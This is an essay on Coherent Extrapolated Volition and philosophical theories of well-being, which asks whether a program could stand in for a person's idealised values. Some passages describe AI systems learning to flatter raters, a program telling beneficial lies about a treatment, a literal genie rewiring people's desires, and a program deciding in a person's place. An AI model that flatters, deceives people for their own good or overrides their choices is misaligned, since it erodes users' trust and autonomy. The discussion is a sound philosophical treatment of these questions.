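# Coherent extrapolated volition and whether a program could stand in for a person's idealised values

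## Choosing, wanting, enjoying and being better off

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that a very powerful artificial intelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than what they ask for now. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in 2004 as a plan for humanity as a whole, but it assumes that there is something a particular person would want under those conditions, and that a program could work out what it is. Philosophers were discussing the first assumption long before computers existed, usually within the theory of well-being, the branch of ethics concerned with what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Everyday language is poorly suited to discussing either assumption, because words such as "wants" and "prefers" cover several things, and a person can have one without the others.

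### The glass on the table

A thirsty woman picks up a glass of bleach, believing it is water. The case comes from a 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, who used it to show that a desire can rest on ignorance. She chooses to drink what is in the glass, but she wants water or, more basically, relief from thirst. Her choice comes from that want plus a false belief, so an observer who inferred her wants from her behaviour alone would conclude that she wants bleach. She would be better off putting the glass down.

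Nobody enjoys bleach, but suppose the glass holds a slow poison that tastes like cold water. She would enjoy the drink and be much worse off for it. A person can also want something without enjoying it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure, but causes a strong desire for itself every morning and severe suffering in anyone who skips it. Neuroscience gives some support for separating wanting from enjoying. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed evidence that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, while desire depends on the dopamine reward system.

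People want some things as a means to something else (instrumental wants) and others for their own sake (intrinsic wants). The philosopher Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she has to cancel the trip and it snows anyway, she gets what she wanted but is no better off. The thirsty woman's desire for the contents of the glass is also instrumental, so learning a single fact is enough to remove it.

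Correcting someone's beliefs about how to get what they want will not remove every harmful desire. In another of Heathwood's cases, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so he isn't mistaken about means. The usual remedy is to count only what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Heathwood prefers to say that eating the pie is good in itself for the man, because he badly wants it, but bad for him all things considered, because the sickness will frustrate many of his other desires, such as going on a hike. A program using the usual remedy would have to predict what the man would want if he were better informed, and the remedy would work only if he then no longer wanted the pie. A program using Heathwood's would have to predict how eating the pie will affect the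 desires the man actually has and will have.

### Three families of theory

Hedonists hold that a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry points out that, if Bentham was right, a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a person who had eighty fulfilling years. John Stuart Mill added quality as a measure, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal pleasure, but critics have long doubted that this is still hedonism, since the ranking now seems to depend on something other than pleasantness. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they thought most enjoyable, such as writing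 a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and take their refusal to show that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance itself promotes pleasure, because people who care about novels or friends for their own sake tend to enjoy them more. That reply has some force, and the machine alone does not refute hedonism.

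Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, with stronger desires counting for more. As Heathwood states the theory, a desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything or even finds out. The would-be novelist on the experience machine has written no novel, so her desire is unfulfilled. To judge a whole life, a desire theorist can add up all its fulfilments and frustrations, or can ask which life the person most wants to lead, and the answers may differ. Parfit's drug is a problem for the first method, because each morning's dose fulfils a strong desire and so adds to the total. Ranking whole lives avoids that problem, but gives a doubtful answer for an orphan raised by monks, who chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Some desire theorists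 therefore count only informed desires, those a person would have if they knew all their options. The standard test of this version is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Others suspect that the theory reverses cause and effect, and that people want to write novels because they already think it a good thing to do.

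Objective list theorists hold that certain things make a person's life better whatever that person's attitude to them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, gives health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience as typical entries. To answer the complaint that such a list looks arbitrary, Reichlin offers a test for membership: most people want the thing most of the time; those who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before; the satisfaction lasts; people who have overlooked its value can come to see it; and they miss it deeply once it is gone. Health easily meets this test, since few people notice it until they fall ill. Reichlin treats these reactions as evidence that a thing is good, not as what makes it good, which separates the view from a desire theory. But because the test relies on what most people want and welcome, it helps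 least with an unusual person such as the grass-counter. Some writers count perfectionism, the view that living well means exercising characteristic human capacities well, as a fourth family of theories. The encyclopedia treats it as one explanation of why items belong on the list.

All three families of theory imply the same thing about the bleach, but they differ in other cases and in the evidence a program would need. A program serving a hedonist's idea of the good would have to track feelings, while one serving a desire theorist's would have to track wants and whether they are fulfilled. A program built on an objective list could in principle recommend friendship to a contented recluse who neither wanted nor enjoyed it.

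### Putting wants into numbers

Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from most to least preferred. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. This works only if the preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than itself.

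For a bare ranking only the order of the numbers matters. Once outcomes are uncertain their sizes matter too, and the standard rule is to multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the thirsty woman's utilities are 0 for staying thirsty, 10 for drinking water and −1,000 for drinking bleach, and let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that the glass holds bleach. The expected utility of drinking is then

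10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*,

which is above zero as long as *p* is under about 1 per cent. She drinks because it has not crossed her mind that the glass might hold anything but water. A warning label would raise *p*, and she would leave the glass alone with exactly the same utilities as before. Someone who watched her drink could explain it by a false belief or by a taste for bleach, and the choice alone would not tell them which.

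These numbers don't measure enjoyment. Heathwood says that early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou believed welfare lay in states of consciousness, and used desires, which they could measure in money, as an indirect measure of it. Later economists kept the measure but dropped that belief. Real people also don't reliably have the consistent ranking that the mathematics needs. Muehlhauser and Helm cite experiments in which choices changed with the wording of the options, and one in which men picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to explain their choice. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the rejected photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. What people do and what they say they want are both evidence of what they want, but both can mislead.

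### Why AI researchers took up the question

A program pursues the goal its makers give it, and making it more capable does not by itself improve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what its ultimate goal could be. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the danger with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppably powerful being that enforces whatever moral theory its owner supplies and takes it completely literally. If it is given hedonism, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single blissful moment. If it is told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people to desire only lying on the ground than to build a world that suits the desires they have.

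This thought experiment depends largely on the genie's literalness. Present-day language models read ordinary requests with a fair amount of common sense, but the gap between choice and benefit has still appeared in them. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) also describes how people say honesty is among the qualities they most value in an AI, but then reward agreement over correction. A model trained on these ratings learns what people choose instead of what they want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares this to teaching to the test, where teachers maximise a measure that was meant to track understanding.

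Writing down the right goal by hand seems hopeless to most people who have considered it. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an explanatory page on AI alignment, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Few of these reduce to one another, and each is hard to define. In an example on the page, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes a universe of tiny programs receiving high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not contain. The page also claims that value is fragile, so that a specification that is 95 per cent right might secure none of the value,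 for instance if it leaves out that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy the result.

That figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that the degree of fragility is controversial and that the famous failures show only what a few people produced after a little thought. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do better. Even so, goals that are easy to program tend to be useless. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) contrasts computing digits of π, which a programmer could specify but which would be unlikely to make a superintelligence safe, with carrying out humanity's CEV, which might turn out well but was far beyond anyone's ability to code.

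Bostrom calls the way round this obstacle indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a method for finding the goal instead of the goal itself. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher contrasts it with direct specification, whose best-known example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A robot that must never let a human come to harm might put everyone into a coma, and each exception added to the rule brings its own vagueness. With an indirect method, the AI would study people and work out what they would have asked for after long thought. Yudkowsky, in a comment on crazy88's essay, saw the attraction as protection against accidentally leaving a value off the list. But the designers still have to get the method right in advance, and Danaher warns that a small mistake in it could be disastrous if the machine that follows it is powerful enough.

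### Four ways to stand in for a person's values

A program that works out what someone would want could have any of four roles, and an argument for giving it one role may not support giving it another.

The right procedure might define what is good for the person. Its output then could not be mistaken, so if a correct run recommended drinking bleach, drinking bleach would be good for her. As crazy88 and the co-author observe, anyone who defines a person's good this way owes a clear and plausible answer in every possible case, and a single absurd verdict refutes the definition.

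The program might *predict* what is good for the person, in which case what is good for them doesn't depend on the program, and the program can be right or wrong about it. A few errors are tolerable here. crazy88 and the co-author treat CEV for a single individual as this kind of prediction, a technique for learning with reasonable accuracy what is of value to someone. It matters a great deal exactly what the program predicts. Yudkowsky's comment uses the example of a woman with a false belief about a glass of bleach. An accurate model of her decisions will predict that she drinks it. To predict what she wants, the program has to separate her aims from her beliefs, replace the false belief with a true one and run the model again.

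The program might *advise* her, by telling her what the glass holds and letting her decide what to do. Laukkonen and colleagues compare this with hiring a doctor or a lawyer, who knows more than the client and guides them, but leaves them the final choice. Advice has to make sense to the person as she is now, so a correct prediction that she couldn't understand would be poor advice. Advice can also be bad even when it leads to good outcomes. Kazeev and Phan argue that a program that optimises only for outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, such as overstating a treatment's chances so that the patient keeps taking it.

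Finally, the program might *decide* in her place, by pouring the bleach away or locking the cupboard. Accuracy alone does not give it the authority to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can be sure what is good for other people and still oppose all interference with how they live. Hardly anyone would object in the bleach case, since the woman would thank the program a moment later. The orphan monk might not thank a program that moved him out of the monastery against his will, even if it had correctly foreseen that he would be happy as a gardener.

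## What Coherent Extrapolated Volition proposes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming its builders already knew how to give it a goal and keep that goal stable. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay. It is informal and often joking, and it contains no algorithm. Many of its examples concern a man called Fred, and most of what they show about him does not depend on anyone else's wishes. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on CEV, people often use the name loosely to mean what an idealised version of a single person would want.

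### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but a friend who wants to help him knows the diamond is in box B. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, destroy A with a flamethrower, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. A friend who handed over box A and saw no problem because Fred had asked for it would not be helping him.

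Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened A and would have been happier opening B. He would predictably regret choosing A, but would be satisfied after choosing B. He wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because he guessed that the diamond was there. If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

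All four give the same answer in Fred's case, and the essay does not choose between them, but in other cases their answers can differ. Suppose box A held a convincing glass imitation, and Fred never found out. He would be happy with it and would never wish he had chosen B, yet he would not have the diamond he wanted, and he would have asked for B if he had known the truth. A program that tracked only disappointment and regret would rate the two boxes about equal. The definition of CEV starts from what a person would choose if informed, though several of the later examples use predicted regret again.

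Volition is Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he picks box A. Picking A is his decision. Extrapolating his volition means working out what he would pick after certain changes. Here the only change is learning one fact, so people skip the step and say that Fred wants box B. It is much harder to work out what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. In the essay he is a hunter-gatherer, so he would need years of education and new skills, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He might then write any of several different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who wrote them. Today's Fred still has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, although he has never heard of AI or paperclips.

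The essay uses "dynamic" to mean a procedure that takes in data about Fred's mind and facts about the world and returns his volition. Calling a program a dynamic doesn't ensure that it does this. Yudkowsky remarks that someone could give the name to a program that imagined Fred replaced with a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves. When a reader asked how extrapolation would be done, he said he had in mind a detailed model of each person's mind. The program would estimate what would happen if new knowledge were inserted into that mind, or if the person thought for a year or spent fifty years growing up. This would make a person's volition a question of fact, which an AI could estimate as it estimates anything else. But the answer would depend on which of these changes the program modelled. A year of thinking and fifty years of living might produce two Freds who disagree, even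 if the program predicted both correctly.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Predictions of this kind get less reliable as the imagined changes get larger. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of this problem, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. Somebody might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one, depending on physical randomness, unknown facts or calculations too large to carry out. Better data would remove some of this spread, but not the part that comes from physical randomness.

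Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose that a person who got a banana tomorrow would not want it, but without one would complain indignantly that they wanted a banana. A program could predict both reactions with complete confidence, so there would be no spread, and still have no way to satisfy the person.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how shaky the steps towards it were. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, they would readily agree with the wish once somebody explained it, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from outrageous or annoying.

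These measures determine how far an AI may act on a prediction. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no one alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As a predicted wish becomes more distant and uncertain, it should weaken much faster as a reason to require something than as a reason to forbid something. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

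He set a stricter limit for humans, who extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives "for their own good". They should normally extrapolate only a short distance, and if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

Spread can naturally be expressed as a probability distribution over the things Fred might want, but the essay gives no formula for muddle or distance. It also gives no numerical threshold for when any of the three is too great. Two programmers who fully accepted the essay could therefore build systems that stopped at very different points.

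### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky describes humanity's CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster", if they "were more the people we wished we were", and if they "had grown up farther together". The AI is to act where the resulting wishes converge and agree, and to extrapolate and interpret them as people would wish.

The example of the boxes illustrates *knew more*. The case is harder if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled in that case.

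*Thought faster* covers mistakes in reasoning rather than missing facts. For example, someone might want to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With an extra week to think, they would see and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking more cleverly, even with extra neurons, and accepts that this adds distance between a person's present volition and their extrapolated one.

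*Were more the people we wished we were* goes further, because it changes the person's motives. In the simpler of two examples, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong, so killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. In the other, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. It also predicts that if his hatred faded, he would give up the plan and be horrified that he had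 ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and describes the distance between Fred and this volition as medium. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, the distance would count as short, and Fred's regret would seem no stranger than his regret about box A.

This argument relies on Fred's own wish to stop hating and does not assume that murder is wrong. If a man were proud of his hatred and hoped to perfect it, the same procedure would make him more murderous. There is also a question of whether Fred's conscience or his hatred should prevail, since his conscience gives him a reason to remove the hatred, but his hatred might also give him a reason to remove the conscience. Yudkowsky favours the conscience partly because he supposes that it would grow with time, but this is a prediction about Fred and could be false of someone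 else.

Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can also make their choices harder or easier to predict. A person unsure what kind of person to become is also unsure about the many smaller decisions that depend on it. But someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were nicer, predictably move to Australia.

*Had grown up farther together* means extrapolating people as they would develop in one another's company, rather than alone in a padded cell. People form their views around others, so a realistic forecast has to include other people. Yudkowsky also thought that some of the forces that make people nicer are social. Other social forces, such as a search for the most appealing trash television, might not be worth including. This clause is awkward for a personal CEV. Extrapolating Fred by himself would leave out the social development the clause requires.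 To include it, the program would have to forecast everyone he would learn from and argue with, and small errors about them could change who Fred becomes in the forecast.

The wishes that the AI acts on must also agree. Between people, agreement depends on how strongly they hold a wish as well as how many hold it. LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a person's extrapolated volition need not be coherent, and that an AI run on one human being "should only act on the coherent parts". Where the person might end up wanting any of several things, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the choice to them.

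*Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that the procedure counts only the desires and traits that Fred would want it to count. This seems circular, because the procedure has to establish which desires Fred wants included before it works out his volition, and some version of Fred has to do the choosing. Yudkowsky answers that people can't define wisdom by asking what definition they would choose if they were wiser, because the question uses the word being defined. They can ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the wiser self that results, keeping track of the growing distance from their current self. This avoids the circularity, but the result depends heavily on the first step, which somebody other than Fred has to choose.

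### A first procedure that can replace itself

The last clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, refers to the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, a procedure the AI runs first to find out what should come after it. The AI would begin by determining which procedure people would want it to use for extrapolating volition, and could then determine, more generally, what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature, a different kind of AI or no AI at all.

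He hoped this would spare the programmers from having to be perfect. They need a starting procedure precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complicated questions, and people's extrapolated wishes can then correct the rest. He compared it to building an AI just clever enough to improve its own code. He admitted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. This did not trouble him as long as people ended up somewhere good, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what Fred's idealised values are, because two equally acceptable procedures might return different sets of values.

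The essay separates this proposal from the design of Yudkowsky's "Nice Place to Live". He thought CEV would work fairly well as a permanent arrangement if it had some extra rules. It should choose a small set of background conditions, more like laws of nature than legal regulations, and not optimise every detail of people's lives. People should be able to understand all of these conditions and learn them in a reasonable time. (His example of an existing background condition is ageing, which he would abolish.) But he wanted the programmers to leave the extra rules out of the initial dynamic because the rules were guesses, added complexity and would be hard to remove later. The rules would also be irrelevant if people turned out not to want to live inside their own extrapolated volition.

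Yudkowsky had mixed up these two purposes when he first wrote the essay, which is why he called it obsolete. In the introduction, dated May 2004, he joked that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. A note adds that the insight took two days. He changed his mind about how much agreement the AI should need before acting. The draft had something like a political compromise between competing wishes. But if the initial dynamic, the starting procedure, demands compromise on everything, people must also compromise on whether to stop compromising, and they may never get away from the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved those rules to the Nice Place to Live and suggested that a strong enough majority might rewrite the initial dynamic. He left the reversal in the published text to show that he was still working on the problem, and said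 that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. He kept the definition and went on defending it, though some readers have taken "obsolete" as a disavowal.

Yudkowsky's hopes for the first stage were also more limited than the definition suggests. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" for civilisation, and not to have their futures decided for them. For that purpose the program would not have to predict anyone exactly. It might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposal, without knowing which people. Yudkowsky expected some wishes of a whole population to be much easier to predict than those of one person, for the same reason that a pollster can forecast an election without knowing how a particular voter will vote. A personal CEV has no population to average over, so this defence of rough prediction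 doesn't apply to it.

### The built-in way out

Yudkowsky complained that everyone else who proposed moral principles for AI forgot to ask what would happen if the principles were wrong. A machine built to follow ten commandments would keep following them even after everybody regretted it. CEV, he argued, needs no separate emergency exit. It looks ahead, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." And if people's extrapolated volitions include a wish not to have those volitions carried out, carrying them out means stopping, so the system either replaces itself with something people do want or shuts down in an orderly way.

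The same reasoning covers two exotic cases, so neither needs special code. If human moral judgement depends on some power of carbon atoms that silicon cannot match, the AI will be unable to predict people's judgements, and Yudkowsky expects the project to fail early, visibly and harmlessly. If the AI can predict people's judgements, and predicts that they would not want a machine without an immortal soul to do so, it stops.

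The exit is weak because it depends on the same prediction it is meant to correct. An AI with a poor model of Fred may wrongly conclude that he would approve, in which case the exit won't be triggered. Fred's objection today might not trigger it either. In the essay, a person's present decision carries some weight in their extrapolated volition, but the predicted horror of their future self may outweigh it. Yudkowsky recognised that a procedure might work as designed and still harm people, so he considered having a human look at the outcome before the AI went ahead.

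### Arbital's later version

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, puts an asterisk after "want" to mark what someone would want after extrapolation, and describes three directions in which to extrapolate a person. The first is more knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, the helper brings lemonade because the friend would ask for it if they could see inside. The second is more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. The third is self-knowledge. A campaigner for a ban on green shoes believes he acts out of goodness, but a printout of his emotions would show him a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. The page also connects extrapolated volition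 to a theory of what the word "right" means.

The three leave out growing up together, and they reduce becoming more the person one wishes to be to self-knowledge and some self-control. This makes the proposal easier to apply to one person. Fred already believes that hatred is no reason to kill, so seeing his own hatred clearly might be enough for him to spare Steve, and the program would not have to model him with a different character. Self-control brings back the earlier difficulty, and Arbital acknowledges that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

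In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to run CEV. Arbital advises against this because a CEV system would pursue an open-ended mission by itself, which is harder to make safe than a limited job. Its goal also refers back to itself, and phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. Developers might have to teach an AI to understand what people mean before telling it to carry out CEV. Arbital recommends that the first advanced system be a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that does a fairly simple task to get humanity out of immediate danger. The people involved could agree in advance to try CEV with their second. In a signed 2023 note, prompted by a flaw in one scheme for combining people's wishes, Yudkowsky added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV at all, however long they deliberated.

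### Someone who prefers pizza in a circle

Circular preferences rule out a utility function, which might seem to leave a program with nothing to extrapolate. Arbital's example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters have produced such preferences by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

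The page offers four ways to help. The helper could give the person the topping they would pick with all three in front of them, or the one they would enjoy most, judged by brain activity. The helper could let them choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or the helper could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle, and use one of the other methods if the answer varied widely with how someone explained this to them. Arbital also lists unhelpful replies, such as refusing to deal with the person because they have no utility function, serving the helper's own favourite, green peppers, or giving pepperoni to a vegetarian because they would like its taste best.

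This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inconsistency makes help impossible. The person's wish not to eat poison is consistent, and an AI can act on it without settling which topping they prefer. But the page does not show that there is a fact about which topping the person really wants. They might pick onions from a table with all three, enjoy pineapple most, and ask for mushrooms after learning that their preferences are circular. Each answer comes from a reasonable method, and the page does not rank the methods. This hardly matters for pizza, but if the person had circular preferences among three careers, the same methods could lead to three different lives. The safest advice on the list is to let the person choose, but then the program would not be providing an answer of its own.

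### Yudkowsky's view in 2025

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares returned to CEV in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "our own stab" at saying whose values a superintelligence should serve, if its makers ever gain some ability to aim one. The AI would look for points on which people would come to agree if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. Where moral disagreements were fundamental, it would look for shared higher-level principles to fall back on. They would include all living humans, as the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle. They expect the AI to solve enough of the problems in human life to make a catastrophic result unlikely, but not all of them.

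Yudkowsky and Soares think the subject is mostly a distraction for now. They argue that nobody can yet put any particular goal into an AI, so it makes no difference which goal would be best, and that discussing the question encourages governments to see superintelligence as a prize worth racing for. They want an international ban instead. They also accept that CEV may be the wrong approach, but its attractive features give them some hope that a better answer exists.

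## The view that a person's good is what their idealised self would want for them

Yudkowsky explained what Fred wants by asking what Fred would choose with more knowledge and more thought. Several philosophers had already used a similar test to define what is good for a person. They imagine the person's idealised self, a better-informed and more rational version of the person, and judge the person's good by what that self would want. The idealisation procedure is the rule that determines which changes turn the actual person into the idealised one. In the most developed theory of this kind, the ideal adviser theory, a person's good is what their idealised self would want the actual person to want or pursue.

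### The case for counting corrected wants

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Like the thirsty woman with the bleach, she would not benefit from getting what she wants. People can also fail to want what would benefit them. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle 1999) describes Cathy, who would love a cat but wrongly believes she is allergic, and Dave, an unhappy loner who doesn't know what good company cats can be and has never thought of getting one. A cat would benefit Dave if what counts is what he would want with better information, but not if only his present wants count.

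On the idealised-self view, whether a cat would be good for Dave depends on whether he would want one if he were well informed. An objective list theory that included companionship would favour the cat either way.

The view also fits the way people question their own wants. Someone who doubts that what they want would be good for them usually suspects that they know too little about it, or that they are giving too much weight to one attractive feature. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) points out that this doubt would shrink if they learned that they would still want themselves to want it when fully informed and rational, and would grow if they learned that they would not. This is probably the best argument for the theory, because it explains why a person would care what their idealised self wanted.

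However, it is hard to say where the correction of a person's wants should stop. Noggle observes that facts alone may not make someone want to go to the opera, so the idealised self needs experience as well. Some tastes take training, so it also needs an education. A shy person might love being a stand-up comedian if they overcame their shyness, so it may also need a different character, but it is unclear which one. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for business school. Beliefs can be corrected by the standard of truth, but there is no comparable standard for character unless the theory already assumes an account of the good life. The case for correcting someone's wants by giving them facts is therefore much stronger than the case for doing so by changing their character.

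### Five definitions

Henry Sidgwick considered a definition of this kind in his *Methods of Ethics* (1874). A man who never regrets a choice may still have chosen badly, because the choice may have changed what he wants, leaving him to live out "the life of a contented pig" when he could have had something better. Sidgwick suggested that to avoid this objection, one would have to identify a man's future good with what he "would now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw where every course of action open to him would lead. The word "now" means that the man judges the pig's life before he has become used to it. Yudkowsky's examples often rely on predicted regret, and a program that only steered people away from choices they would regret could leave them as contented pigs.

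John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life in 1971. As crazy88 and the co-author quote him, a person's good is the plan they would decide on after reflecting carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out the available plans. Richard Brandt (1979) defined the good as what a person would rationally desire. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive, or result from, "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly confronting the person with the relevant information at the right moments, without praising or scolding them. If the man with the cherry allergy still longed for the pie after vividly imagining the sickness many times, Brandt would count his longing as rational.

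John Harsanyi (1982) defined a person's rational wants as the preferences they would have if they had all the relevant factual information, always reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition excludes what a person would choose in a rage, even if they were well informed.

Railton's "Facts and Values", another 1986 paper, defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in his thinking or choice of means. The phrase "want himself to want" makes the definition about what the idealised person would advise his actual self to pursue.

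### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton calls the actual person A and the idealised self A+. In his main example, A is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk.

The procedure first turns Lonnie into Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus sees that Lonnie is homesick but also dehydrated, a common condition in tourists that they often can't feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon improve his condition and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how much Lonnie would dislike them.

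The theory is about what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's stomach and tastes, not what he would like to drink as Lonnie-Plus. He would want himself to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy that want. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he craves milk.

Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's condition, not because Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have them. Lonnie-Plus wants this because he knows those facts. Railton compares him with someone who knows all the relevant physics and estimates a one-in-five chance that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate. The physics explains the estimate, not the other way round. Facts about a person's condition can also explain how that person fares. Tad, a traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, wants clear fluids,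 drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Tad would have recovered even if he had chosen clear fluids by luck.

Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks about things that are good in themselves. In Zhuang's example, David, also miserable abroad, wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that Railton cannot satisfactorily explain why the festival would be good for David. If only the idealised David can tell that it would be, the theory may explain David's good by what David thinks is good for him, which is circular. If the explanation is that David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind and is not objective in the way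 Railton wanted. If only the idealised David loves music, the actual David may feel nothing for it and have no reason to go.

The circularity objection is weak because there can be a fact about what David would want even if no observer knows it. The last problem is harder. It arises whenever idealisation gives someone a new want instead of a better way to satisfy an old one.

### From wants to advice

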